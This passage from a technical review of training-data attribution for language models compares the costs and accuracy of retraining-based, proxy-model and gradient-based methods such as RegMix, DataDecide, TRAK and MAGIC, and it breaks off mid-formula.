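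Matching the ratio used for CIFAR-10 takes 400 times as much compute and reveals effects 20 times smaller. Even then, nobody can know whether the interesting effects are that large before measuring them.

### Simfluence needs fewer runs, but each is a full run

Simfluence depends on training runs being cheap to repeat, but in a footnote Guu and colleagues call the pretraining of large language models "currently an exception". Even so, Simfluence would need surprisingly few pretraining runs.

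Fitting the simulator takes at least $2n$ recorded steps. If a run goes through the data once, in batches of $B$ sequences, it has $n/B$ steps. The minimum number of runs is therefore

$$\frac{2n}{n/B} = 2B$$

With the Pythia batch size of 1,024, this takes 2,048 runs. The size of the corpus doesn't change that number, because a larger corpus adds unknowns and steps in the same proportion. For the 1-billion-parameter model, 2,048 full runs would take about 170,000 GPU-hours and cost $340,000. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each run costs $1 million, so the same number of runs at the same batch size would cost $2 billion.

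The minimum assumes records without noise. Guu and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments had between about $5n$ and $13n$ steps, equivalent to roughly 5,000 to 13,000 pretraining runs. For the 1-billion-parameter model, these runs would cost between $0.9 million and $2.2 million. Even that many runs may be too few, because each recorded change in the loss combines the effects of 1,024 sequences, while the fine-tuning batches had only four examples.

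Smaller batches would reduce the number of runs but make each one much slower. With one sequence per batch, two runs would be enough in theory. But each run would have to process Pythia's 146 million sequences one at a time, instead of taking 143,000 steps in which many GPUs process a batch together. The fitted values also would not apply to a model trained with large batches.

Recording the losses is manageable by comparison. Computing the loss on a text takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so measuring one target sequence after every step adds about 0.03% to the compute for a run with batches of 1,024 sequences. Measuring about 3,000 targets after every step would double the compute for the run.

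The fitting would be harder, because Pythia's data would give 293 million unknowns for each target. The exact formula that Guu and colleagues use involves a table with a row and a column for each unknown, which would have almost $10^{17}$ entries. An iterative method could avoid building the table, but it would have to solve a separate problem with 293 million unknowns for every target.

Existing pretraining runs may not be usable even if there are enough of them. The software that trained the PolyPythias models shuffles the documents and then packs them into sequences of equal length. Van der Wal and colleagues point out that different seeds therefore produce different sequences, not just a different order of the same ones. Hardly any sequence would appear in more than one run, so a simulator with two values for each sequence could not separate the sequences' effects. It would need values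 for whole documents and a record of which pieces of them were in each batch.

More runs would also not change the fact that Simfluence gives each example the same two values throughout training. This may be tolerable in a short fine-tuning run. But pretraining starts from random weights, and van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' answers were close to random until about step 1,000 and that most of the improvement in accuracy came later. In a one-pass run, a document might appear at any of these stages, and its fitted values would average over all of them.

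### Does cheaper compute solve the problem?

Training runs do become faster. The CIFAR-100 networks that Feldman and Zhang trained in 2020 took about four hours each, nearly 850 times as long as the 17 seconds that Ilyas and colleagues needed per network two years later. The datasets, networks and GPUs were different, so the ratio doesn't measure progress in any one of them. But a method that seems to need too much compute with ordinary training code may become practical once somebody optimises the code for many small runs.

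Even if compute becomes cheaper, 300,000 runs on half the data will still cost as much as 150,000 full runs. A developer that spends a large part of its budget on one pretraining run cannot afford thousands more of the same size, and when compute becomes cheaper it will probably train a larger model. Cheaper compute mainly makes it possible to repeat the training of older or smaller models.

Even if models stopped growing and the price of compute halved every two years, the $150 billion cost of the 8-billion-parameter model's runs would take about 25 years to fall to $25 million. The same number of runs costs that much for the 1-billion-parameter model today.

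In practice, researchers have repeated pretraining only a few times. Van der Wal and colleagues list earlier collections of 25 runs of BERT, an older kind of language model, and ten runs of GPT-2 models with up to 355 million parameters. The largest models on their list have 7 billion parameters; Madaan and colleagues (2024) trained ten of them on 210 billion tokens each. Limited compute kept the PolyPythias models to at most 410 million parameters. The 1.5-billion-parameter experiment from 2026 had three runs for each setting.

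Far more runs than these would be affordable. By the formula above, each of the 7-billion-parameter runs took about $9\times10^{21}$ FLOP, or $12,000 at the assumed speed and price, so a thousand would cost $12 million. But researchers can learn a lot about how stable training is from ten runs, though they would learn almost nothing about the influence of a single document from so few.

To estimate what is affordable now, take a budget of $1 million, the price of one run of the 8-billion-parameter model. The answer depends on how much text each model trains on. A well-known scaling law, Chinchilla, recommends about 20 tokens per parameter for the best use of a fixed training budget, which for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model is 8.2 billion tokens. The actual model trained on 300 billion, about 730 per parameter, and van der Wal and colleagues observed that all their benchmarks kept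 improving beyond the recommended amount. The table shows the largest model that the budget would cover at each ratio, with every run using half of the data:

| Number of runs | Largest model at 20 tokens per parameter | Largest model at 730 tokens per parameter | Effect that is two standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 billion parameters | 570 million | $0.13\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | 1.1 billion | 180 million | $0.04\sigma$ |
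| 300,000 | 200 million | 33 million | $0.007\sigma$ |

Thousands of pretraining runs are therefore feasible for models of up to one or two billion parameters if they train on relatively little text, and for models of a few hundred million parameters if they train on as much text per parameter as Pythia did. These size estimates are somewhat high, because small models often use GPUs less efficiently than assumed here.

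A larger budget helps only modestly. When the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, the compute for a run grows with the square of the model's size, so ten times the money buys the same number of runs for a model only about three times as large. Spending the extra money on more runs of the same model also makes the smallest measurable effect only about three times smaller.

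## What can be learned from fewer runs, coarser data groups or smaller models?

Developers who cannot repeat pretraining thousands of times can still learn from more limited retraining experiments. They can measure the effect of whole sources of text instead of single documents, use small models in place of large ones, fit several experiments into one run, or test a single passage they already have reason to suspect.

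### Regression on sources

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) uses a regression with only 17 inputs to choose pretraining data. Each input is one source's share of the training text. The sources come from the Pile, a public text collection, and include Wikipedia, GitHub and a web crawl called Pile-CC.

The researchers drew 512 random mixtures of the sources and trained a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each. Some mixtures came mostly from a few sources, while others were more even. The researchers measured each model's loss on held-out text from Pile-CC and fitted a regression function that predicts this loss from each source's share of the mixture. The function can evaluate a million new mixtures in less than ten seconds, so they could search for those with the lowest predicted loss. They averaged the 100 best and trained a large model on the result.

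The simplest version of the function is linear. If $p_j$ is the share of source $j$, the predicted loss is

$$\hat L = w_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{17} w_j\,p_j$$

This is a datamodel whose inputs are shares instead of ones and zeros. The shares always add up to 1, so the weights show only how the sources compare with each other, as with subsets of a fixed size. Liu and colleagues also fitted LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees and can represent thresholds and interactions between sources.

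They tested both functions on mixtures that they had not used in the fitting. The rank correlations between predicted and actual losses were:

| Models used for testing | Linear | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|
| 256 models, 1 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| 256 models, 60 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 64 models, 1 billion parameters, 25 billion tokens | 0.88 | 0.97 |

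Together, the 512 small runs used about 2% as much compute as a single billion-parameter run. Even so, the model trained on the mixture that Liu and colleagues predicted would be best had the lowest loss of the 64 large models.

These correlations are far higher than the 0.32 that datamodels reached on single CIFAR-10 runs. One reason is that the regression has 30 runs for each source, while those datamodels had two for each image. A more important reason is probably that a source's share can range from 0 to 100%, which changes the loss much more than swapping one random half of a dataset for another. The wide range may also explain why the linear function did worse than LightGBM, since curvature in the loss is easier to detect over that range than across random halves.

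For a fixed amount of compute, training more models improved predictions more than training each model for longer, at least once each model had trained on about 0.25 billion tokens. Fitting to 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than fitting to 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

### Opposite effects within a source

A regression on sources gives every document in a source the same score, so helpful and harmful documents can cancel out. Suppose that 500 of a source's 1,000 documents each lower the loss on a target by 0.0002, compared with the text that would replace them, and the other 500 each raise it by 0.0002. Changing the source's share adds or removes both kinds in equal numbers, so the source's estimated effect is zero. But deleting only the harmful half would lower the loss by 0.1.

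A source that scores as clearly useful can have the same problem. If 600 of its documents help and 400 do harm, the source as a whole lowers the loss by 200 × 0.0002 = 0.04, so someone following the regression would use more of it. The 600 helpful documents alone would lower the loss by 0.12. More runs would not reveal this, because every mixture draws on both kinds of document in the same proportion.

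Dividing the sources into finer groups would reduce the cancellation. With 30 runs for each group, 1,000 groups would need 30,000 small models, and training them all would take only about 1.2 times the compute of one of the billion-parameter runs. The number of models needed would probably be higher, because each group would make up a smaller share of the text and its effect would be harder to distinguish from seed noise. Fitting a function that includes interactions would also mean estimating many more of them.

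Developers also have to choose the groups before the runs start. If they group the data by source and later want to know the effect of medical text, which may be scattered across web pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia, they can't work it out from each source's share of the data.

### Do small models respond to data as large ones do?

RegMix assumes that the best mixture for a tiny model is also the best for a large one. The experiment supports this for the average loss on one kind of web text. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested a similar assumption on six sets of text, including general web pages and questions about short passages.

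The researchers trained language models on ten corpora. Six were samples of existing collections, such as Wikipedia or scientific papers, and selection algorithms produced the other four. The largest models, with 760 million parameters, served as the reference. Smaller proxy models, with as few as 40 million parameters, stood in for them. Each model trained on an amount of text proportional to its size. For each test set, they then checked whether the corpora that gave the proxy a low loss also gave the reference a low loss.

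The losses of proxies with 57 million parameters correlated strongly with the reference model's, although training a proxy took 175 times less compute. (An appendix instead describes the small model in this comparison as having 80 million parameters and using 85 times less compute.) For the smallest proxies, which used 370 times less compute, the agreement was weaker on two sets of factual questions, SQuAD and TriviaQA, but remained high on the other four test sets.

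A proxy model could be informative about a task even if it performed badly on it. On two multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag and COPA, some proxies scored no better than random guessing, but their losses still tracked the reference model's. Like the margins in datamodels, the loss can show small improvements long before the right answer becomes the model's first choice.

The ten corpora were very different, which makes high correlations easier to get. One consisted of Markdown files, and another contained text that an algorithm had selected as the most harmful to performance. If a small model and a large one both do badly after training on such text, we learn little about whether they would agree on which of two similar web crawls is better.

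### Picking the better of two corpora

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) set a harder test with 25 corpora, many of them variants of the same collection. Some used different filters to select the best pages from one web crawl, and others mixed two collections in different proportions. A regression on sources would treat several of the filtered versions as identical.

The researchers trained models of 14 sizes on each corpus, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds for each combination. That made 1,050 models, although below 1 billion parameters the second and third runs stopped after a quarter of the largest model's training budget, or earlier if they had finished. They ranked the corpora by the accuracy of the billion-parameter models, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests and three seeds, and checked how often results from small models would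 have identified the better of two corpora.

Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. The 25 corpora form 300 pairs, so this is roughly 240 correct choices, compared with the 150 expected by chance. By the formula used earlier, a run of this size takes about nine GPU-hours, about 44 times less compute than a billion-parameter run.

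Some of the errors are probably due to noise rather than a real difference between small and large models. For some corpora, the accuracy of billion-parameter models had a standard deviation across seeds of up to two percentage points on most tests. When two corpora differ by less than that, even three large runs may not be enough to identify the better one.

Other errors occur because one corpus is better for small models and another for large ones. Ranking corpora at a single model size cannot predict such a crossover. Instead, one can train models of several sizes on each corpus, fit a curve and extrapolate it. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none led to better decisions than using the same compute for a single size. They often saw the curves cross, but found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise.

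Results also depended on the test. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small models gave useful rankings with five orders of magnitude less compute than the target. On BoolQ, rankings were almost never better than chance unless they came from the billion-parameter runs themselves. Replacing accuracy with the probability of the correct answer raised the share of correct decisions on two programming tests from near chance to about 80%, but didn't help on two mathematics tests.

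### Does the agreement extend to individual examples?

Attribution usually concerns single examples, and the evidence that proxies work for these comes mostly from images. For four CIFAR-10 test images, Khaddaj and colleagues removed various training images, including those that seemed most influential or most similar to the target, and trained eight networks of each size on every reduced dataset. Across these datasets, the average margins of networks with 0.7 million parameters had a roughly linear relationship with those of networks with 45 million. Similarly, Ilyas and colleagues found that their datamodels still worked for a larger network, though less accurately.

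They also computed attribution scores for image classifiers with the gradient-based method TRAK, and tested the scores by retraining the largest network. On ImageNet, scores from networks up to 1,000 times smaller had an LDS of at least 0.19, compared with 0.21 for scores from the largest network itself. The difference is small, but both values are far below the maximum of 1. If errors in TRAK cause most of that gap, these errors could hide a disagreement between small and large networks that a more accurate method would reveal.

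For language models, the proxies' losses tracked the reference's on the great majority of individual HellaSwag questions, but less well on SQuAD. Some of the mismatch may be seed noise, since van der Wal and colleagues found that even models of the same size, trained on the same data, often get different questions right.

Selecting individual training documents seems to require a proxy closer in size to the reference model than comparing whole corpora does. Khaddaj and colleagues used attribution scores from proxies of different sizes to select training text for the 760-million-parameter model. Proxies of every size led to much better results than random selection, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the reference model's compute. For whole corpora, the losses still agreed at a 175-fold gap.

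A proxy is also informative only about behaviour that it shows in some form. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) added synthetic mathematics problems to the pretraining data of models of four sizes. Only models with at least 546 million parameters learned to solve such problems. To a developer using the smallest model, with 179 million parameters, as a proxy, the problems would have seemed useless as training data.

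### Ten experiments in one run

In that study, Bordt and Pawelczyk mainly set out to show that one pretraining run can serve several experiments at once. They retrained OLMo-2-1B, an open language model with 1.5 billion parameters, on 210 billion tokens, with ten separate changes to its training. Nine changed the text, and one added a faint numerical watermark to the model's input. Together the changes affected 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the total. They then repeated the procedure with models of 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters, training each size once.

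One of the experiments added benchmark questions with their answers to the training text. This inflated the model's score by about one percentage point for questions that appeared four times and by 19 points for those that appeared 144 times. Another experiment inserted facts about invented people and things. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model assigned to these facts and adjusted how often they would appear in later batches. By the end, the model answered 25% of questions about the facts correctly.

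The savings grow with the size of the model. By the earlier estimate, pretraining a model with 8 billion parameters costs $1 million, so doing ten experiments in one run instead of ten would save $9 million.

The saving depends on an assumption of independence. Let $Y_i^{A}$ be the outcome of experiment $i$ in a run that includes the set of experiments $A$. The experiments are independent if

$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \quad\text{and}\quad Y_i^{\{i\}\cup T}$$

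have the same distribution for every set $T$ of other experiments. In that case, the outcome of experiment $i$ in the shared run, minus its outcome in an unmodified run, measures the effect of experiment $i$ alone.

Random subsets can be used to estimate an average effect without this assumption, but a shared run requires it because all ten experiments are always present. If the added mathematics problems also made the model better at recalling invented facts, researchers would attribute that improvement to the facts experiment.

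### Testing for interference

Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore devised a test that developers can do before the main run. They took the original OLMo-2-1B's checkpoint at 210 billion tokens and trained it for a few more steps, replacing about 1% of the text with data from one experiment. Then they measured the outcomes of all the experiments. Repeating this for each experiment produces a table in which the entry in row $j$ and column $i$ shows how the data for experiment $j$ affect the outcome of experiment $i$. If the experiments are independent, only the diagonal entries should differ from zero. A final row shows the outcomes when the model trains on the data from all the experiments together.

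To check that the test could detect interference, the researchers applied it to benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC Easy raised accuracy on ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 percentage points. In their own experiments, the effects of one experiment's data on another's results were small and not statistically significant, and training on all the datasets together gave similar results to training on each alone. They consider the test unsuitable for one of the ten experiments, which studied whether a model can complete texts word for word without having seen them in that form.

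A few steps of extra training can't reveal interference that takes a whole run to develop. For instance, mathematics problems seen from the beginning might change how the model learns from later text. But five of the ten experiments repeated earlier studies that had used separate runs, and all five reproduced the main findings. These comparisons concerned general patterns, such as which kinds of unusual text a model memorizes most easily, so they could have missed a moderate amount of interference.

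The changes had little effect on the model as a whole. On 10,000 benchmark questions that were not part of any experiment, the modified model scored 55.15% and the original scored 55.51%. Bordt and Pawelczyk did not investigate how many experiments one run can include, and they warn against combining experiments that change a large share of the data or target similar behaviour.

The method shows what happens when researchers add data they chose in advance. It can't trace an unexpected behaviour to its source, because nobody would have known to vary the relevant documents. Most of the changes also involved far more than one document, and each experiment modified at least 19 million tokens. When the researchers tested whether they could use the model's loss to identify ordinary texts it had been trained on exactly once, they found no signal.

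### One passage, with and without

In *Learned, Then Lost*, Speck and Shepard (2026) measured the effect of a single passage by training pairs of models that differed in one row of one batch. They used GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, and trained it from random weights on 2.5 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Training took 9,536 steps, each using a batch of 256 rows of 1,024 tokens.

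In three runs, they replaced one row at step 200 with another that contained a 194-token passage. The first passage described Jimmie Nicol, a drummer who briefly replaced Ringo Starr in the Beatles. The second was about an invented Beatles pianist called Gizmo Harrington, and the third consisted of random characters. The rest of the replacement row was the same in all three runs. In a fourth run, which they call the twin, they left the original row in place. They did all four runs with each of eight seeds, 32 runs in total.

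The seed fixed the starting weights and the order of the data, and the software made every calculation repeatable. The researchers compared digital fingerprints to confirm that the four models with the same seed had identical weights before the replacement. Any later difference must therefore come from the replaced row. Comparing two models with the same seed gives the exact effect for that run, without seed noise. Repeating the comparison across the eight seeds shows how much the effect varies between runs.

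A model and its twin differ in the whole row, so comparing them would not isolate the passage. Speck and Shepard instead compared two models with the same seed that had seen different passages. If $L_A(A)$ is the loss on passage $A$ of the model that saw it, and $L_B(A)$ is the loss on the same passage of the model that saw passage $B$, the effect of seeing $A$ is

$$L_B(A) - L_A(A)$$

which is positive if the model has learned something from the passage. The averages over eight seeds were:

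| Passage | Effect 50 steps later | Effect at the end of training | Smallest effect the test could reliably detect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gizmo Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | 0.010 | 0.025 |
| Jimmie Nicol (real) | 0.044 | −0.009 | 0.079 |

An effect of 0.039 means the model gave each correct token about 4% more probability on average. Fifty steps after the replacement, the effect was positive for both passages with all eight seeds. By the end of training, neither effect was distinguishable from zero.

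For the invented pianist, this is good evidence that the model forgot much of what it had learned. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.025, so it would probably have found one of 0.039. For Jimmie Nicol, the smallest effect the test could reliably detect was almost twice the original one, so it could have missed the effect even if none of it had faded. All the models were also trained on an article about Nicol in the corpus, which may have reduced the difference between them.

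The test became less sensitive because pairing removes less noise as training continues. We calculate from the reported statistics that the standard deviation of the effect between seeds rose from about 0.009 after 50 steps to 0.022 at the end for the invented pianist, and from about 0.011 to 0.069 for Nicol. A tiny change in the weights at step 200 alters every later update, so two models that start out identical gradually diverge for reasons that have little to do with the passage. If the true remaining effect for the pianist were 0.010, detecting it with 80% probability would take about 40 seeds.

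The distance between the models' weights shows the same drift. By the end of training, the models with a replaced row were 44% as far from their twins as models with different seeds were from each other. The random characters moved the weights about as far as the prose did, so the distance gives almost no information about what the model read. Speck and Shepard conclude that weight distance is a misleading measure of influence.

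Before training the models, the researchers had planned a different main test. They would check whether the two prose passages had different effects on the loss barrier, which is how much the loss rises when the weights of a model and its twin are averaged in various proportions. They found no significant difference, and only later added the tests of what the models remembered. The early effect is so consistent that it probably isn't an accident of choosing among many tests, but a planned replication is needed to confirm the fading.

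The result also depends on when the passage appeared. It came about 2% of the way through training, so the model had more than 9,000 steps left to forget it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that watermarks from late in training were easier to detect than early ones, so a passage near the end would probably have left a larger effect. The test also measured the passage's effect on the model's loss on that same passage, which is usually the easiest kind of influence to measure.

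Each run took 9.8 hours, and testing every row in the corpus this way, with eight seeds, would take almost 20 million runs. Paired training is therefore useful for checking a document that another method has singled out, but impractical for finding one.

| Study | Unit of data | Runs | Model size | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 17 sources | 512, plus test runs | 1 million parameters, tested at up to 1 billion | Which mixture of sources gives the lowest loss? |
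| Khaddaj and colleagues | 10 whole corpora | One per corpus at each size | 40 million to 760 million | Do small and large language models respond alike to a change of corpus? |
| Magnusson and colleagues | 25 whole corpora | 1,050 | 4 million to 1 billion | Which of two corpora will produce the better large model? |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | Ten planned changes, each to at least 19 million tokens | One at each of four sizes | 179 million to 2.7 billion | What does adding this data do? |
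| Speck and Shepard | One passage of 194 tokens | 32 | 124 million | What did the model learn from this passage, and did it last? |

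## How well do methods without retraining predict what retraining would show?

Gradient-based methods estimate influence from one trained model or a few, so they need far fewer training runs than datamodels. To test these estimates, researchers retrain models on random subsets of the training data and compute the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs. Reported scores range from about 0, which is no better than chance, to almost 1.

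### Treating a network as a linear model

Logistic regression is a classifier that computes a weighted sum of its inputs and converts it to a probability. Without refitting the model, statisticians can estimate the effect of removing one training example by taking a single step of Newton's method from the trained weights. *TRAK* extends this method to neural networks by replacing the network with a linear approximation.

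Let $f(x;\theta)$ be the log-odds that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the correct answer on $x$. Let $\theta^*$ be the trained weights and $g(x)$ the gradient of $f$ at those weights. For weights close to $\theta^*$,

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta^*)+g(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta^*)$$

This has the form of logistic regression, with the gradient in place of the inputs. But the gradient has one number for every weight in the network, often many millions, which is too many for the regression. TRAK therefore multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, $\psi(x)$. Khaddaj and colleagues explain that this random projection preserves the properties of the gradients that matter for the regression.

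If $\Psi$ is the table of shortened gradients for all training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of $z_i$, the score of $z_i$ for the target $x$ is

$$\tau_i(x)=\psi(x)^\top(\Psi^\top\Psi)^{-1}\psi(z_i)\,(1-p_i)$$

Suppose that each shortened gradient has only one entry, which is 3 for the target and 2, 1 and −1 for three training examples. Then $\Psi^\top\Psi=4+1+1=6$. If the network gives the examples' correct labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the scores are 0.1, 0.25 and −0.25. The first example has the largest gradient in the target's direction, but its score is small because the network is already confident about its label. Adding a duplicate of it would raise $\Psi^\top\Psi$ to 10 and lower its score to 0.06, so the formula partly accounts for redundancy.

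Finally, TRAK averages over several separately trained networks, because the gradients of any one of them partly reflect its random seed.

*TRAK* reports that its scores could predict retraining as well as datamodels while taking 100 to 1,000 times less time to compute. The results are for ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and for BERT on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. The datamodels in this comparison seem to have been fitted to thousands of networks, not the 300,000 that Ilyas and colleagues used for their most accurate ones. Scores can also match these datamodels and still predict retraining only modestly well. On ImageNet, Khaddaj and colleagues measured an LDS of only 0.21 for TRAK.

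### Selecting training data with weak scores

Engstrom, Feldmann and Mądry (2024), in *DsDm*, used such estimates to choose pretraining data for language models. They picked a few target tasks, estimated how much each candidate text from a large web crawl would lower the loss on those tasks, and trained on the texts with the best scores. If a linear datamodel is correct, this gives the best possible subset of a given size. They estimated the scores with small models and trained larger ones on the selected text. They report that the larger models performed about as well as models trained with twice the compute on data selected in other ways.

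A common alternative is to select text that resembles a trusted reference collection. Matlin and colleagues, summarising DsDm and a later study, note that this method did no better than random selection for models with 125 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

Good selection doesn't require accurate scores for individual documents. If the estimated scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with the true effects, and both followed a bell curve, the top fifth of documents by estimated score would still have true effects averaging 0.28 standard deviations better than those of random documents. Over hundreds of thousands of documents, that adds up to a large improvement. So DsDm's results are good evidence that the scores contain useful information, but little evidence that a particular document had the effect its score suggests.

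### Differentiating through a whole training run

MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom developed for attributing a single model's behaviour, does not need TRAK's linear approximation of the network. It gives each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training, with 1 meaning that the example is present and 0 that it is absent. It then calculates how the final output changes with each weight, following the effect through every step of the run:

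$$f(w)\approx f(1,\dots,1)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_i-1)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}$$

The derivatives are exact, but using them to predict a removal is still an approximation, because changing a weight from 1 to 0 is not a small change. Consider a model with one parameter that starts at 0. Training moves it halfway towards the number 2 and then halfway towards the number 4, so it goes from 0 to 1 to 2.5. With weights on the two examples, the final value is

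$$w_1+2w_2-\tfrac12w_1w_2$$

At $w_1=w_2=1$ the derivatives are 0.5 and 1.5, and they correctly predict that removing the first example lowers the result from 2.5 to 2 and that removing the second lowers it to 1. Removing both lowers it to 0, but the derivatives predict 0.5 because they leave out the interaction between the examples.

The algorithm calculates the derivatives by going backwards through training, from the last step to the first. Saving the model's state after every step would take too much storage, so the algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. Each target requires its own backward pass, which in practice takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

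Ilyas and Engstrom tested the method by removing a random 1% of the training data, retraining with the same seed, and comparing the predicted and actual losses. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the LDS was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on instructions and answers using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. There the LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC (a version of influence functions that approximates the curvature layer by layer) did no better than chance. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more data, up to 20%, as the two-example case would suggest.

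The comparison puts TRAK at a disadvantage because TRAK averages over models, while the test concerns a single run. Fixing the seed also makes a score close to 1 possible, because seed noise no longer limits the score.

Whether MAGIC is faster than TRAK depends on the number of targets. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one A100, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times longer because they first have to process the gradients of the whole training set. They can then add targets with little extra computation, so they would be faster than MAGIC overall starting somewhere between 20 and 100 targets.

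One full run of the 1-billion-parameter language model considered earlier costs $166, so each target would cost about $500 to $830. The $25 million needed for 300,000 runs on half the data would pay for at least 30,000 targets. For the 8-billion-parameter model, each target would cost $3 million to $5 million.

These estimates assume the method works for such long runs. It requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in an example's weight has a predictable effect. Many ordinary training procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can take work. One workaround is to start the attribution a few hundred steps into training, but this ignores the influence of all the data used before that point.

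### Covering many targets with fewer passes

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of backward passes needed when there are many targets. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of several targets' losses returns the same weighted sum of their influence scores. To separate the individual targets' scores, the method adds a forward pass that measures how closely each target's scores align with the sum. It then estimates each target's scores from the part that lies in the directions measured so far.

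Suppose that target A has scores of 2 and 0 for two training examples, and target B has scores of 0 and 1. A pass for A + B returns (2, 1). The estimates are (1.6, 0.8) for A and (0.4, 0.2) for B. They add up to the right total, but the estimate for B gives most of the influence to the first example, whose actual score for B is 0.

If we measured only A, its scores would be exact and the total squared error would fall from 1.6 to 1, but we would learn nothing about B. Minimising the total error therefore favours targets with large scores. Chen and colleagues developed one algorithm, MAGE, to minimise the total error and another, SPELL, that treats all targets as equally important, as the LDS does.

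They tested both on ResNet-9 with CIFAR-10, and on a language model with 92 million parameters that they fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. The table shows the LDS for 500 targets after removing 1% of the data:

| Method | Backward passes | CIFAR-10 | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Measuring 50 targets individually | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
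| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| Measuring 100 targets individually | 100 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL reached about half of MAGIC's LDS with a fifth of the passes. That may be worthwhile for someone who needs a rough answer for every target. Someone who cares about 100 particular targets would do better to measure those individually, because their scores would be as accurate as MAGIC's. Each pass takes three to five times the compute of a training run, so 100 passes are equivalent to 300 to 500 runs, not counting the forward passes. This is feasible for a small fine-tuning job but not for pretraining a large model.

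Accuracy also depends on the setting. When Chen and colleagues removed 5% of the data instead of 1%, MAGIC's LDS fell to 0.78 on CIFAR-10 but stayed above 0.99 on TinyStories.

### What goes wrong over thousands of steps?

The language models in these tests started from pretrained weights. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) applied MAGIC to models trained from scratch. The training data was half web text and half synthetic arithmetic, and the targets were arithmetic problems that required a combination of operations absent from training. They scored each block of 512 tokens.

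For a model with 86 million parameters, the full run of 30,518 steps was too long. Going backwards, the derivatives grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. Over the whole run, that multiplies them by at least $10^{53}$, while the usual 32-bit number format only goes up to about $3\times10^{38}$. As a result, 44.7% of the blocks had no finite score. Lee and colleagues then repeated the calculation with a cap on the derivatives, which gave every block a score, but the LDS was only 0.22 with one seed and 0.17 with another. Neither was distinguishable from chance. (With 12 retrained subsets per seed, the test could also have missed a moderate correlation.)

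A number format with a larger range might not help. If a derivative is enormous, the straight-line approximation usually holds only for extremely small changes in an example's weight, and removing the example is not a small change. The gradual drift between Speck and Shepard's paired models is an example of this problem.

MAGIC worked well over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints of a 152-million-parameter model, ranging from before it could solve the problems to after it had mostly learned to, and attributed only the next 100 steps from each. The median LDS was at least 0.86 in all four cases and at least 0.99 in three. Comparing gradients at a single checkpoint, as simpler methods do, gave an LDS near zero on the same retrained models. With the smaller model, MAGIC's LDS fell to −0.08 over 400 steps. Batch size and the number of steps both changed in these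 experiments, so we can't tell which caused the failure.

The successful tests cover only how removing a block from those 100 steps would change the loss at the end of them, but developers usually want to know about the finished model.

The scores also did not carry over to other runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the rank correlation between the two sets of scores for the same blocks was between −0.01 and 0.09. Ilyas and Engstrom are right that averaging over seeds can recover the average influence, but it could take many seeds. If scores from different seeds have a correlation of 0.09, then by a rough calculation, averaging ten runs gives a correlation of 0.7 with the true average, and reaching 0.9 takes more than 40 runs.

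Patterns across whole types of data were more stable. Worked arithmetic examples were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5% of blocks as in the training data, and also among the most harmful 5%, so their average score was close to zero. But when Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples and continued training for eight passes through the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. After removing the same amount of random data, it solved 148. Someone who added up the scores would have concluded that worked examples hardly mattered, although the model could not learn the skill without them. (They also had the same format as the test problems, which may explain part of the effect.)

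Other methods that follow the course of training approximate its steps instead of differentiating them exactly, which can add further errors. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examines these errors. One source is assuming plain gradient descent when the model was trained with a different optimiser. Adam and its variant AdamW keep running averages of past gradients and use them to scale each update, so removing an example also changes the size of later updates. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the method of Deng and colleagues as accounting for these averages and for weight decay, the gradual shrinking of weights during training.

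### Attribution during and after pretraining

Two methods avoid the long backward pass and can therefore cover pretraining. In-Run Data Shapley, from *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, divides the credit for each training step as the step happens. In its simplest version, the score is

$$\sum_{t:\,i\in c_t}\eta_t\;g_t(z_i)\cdot g_t(x)$$

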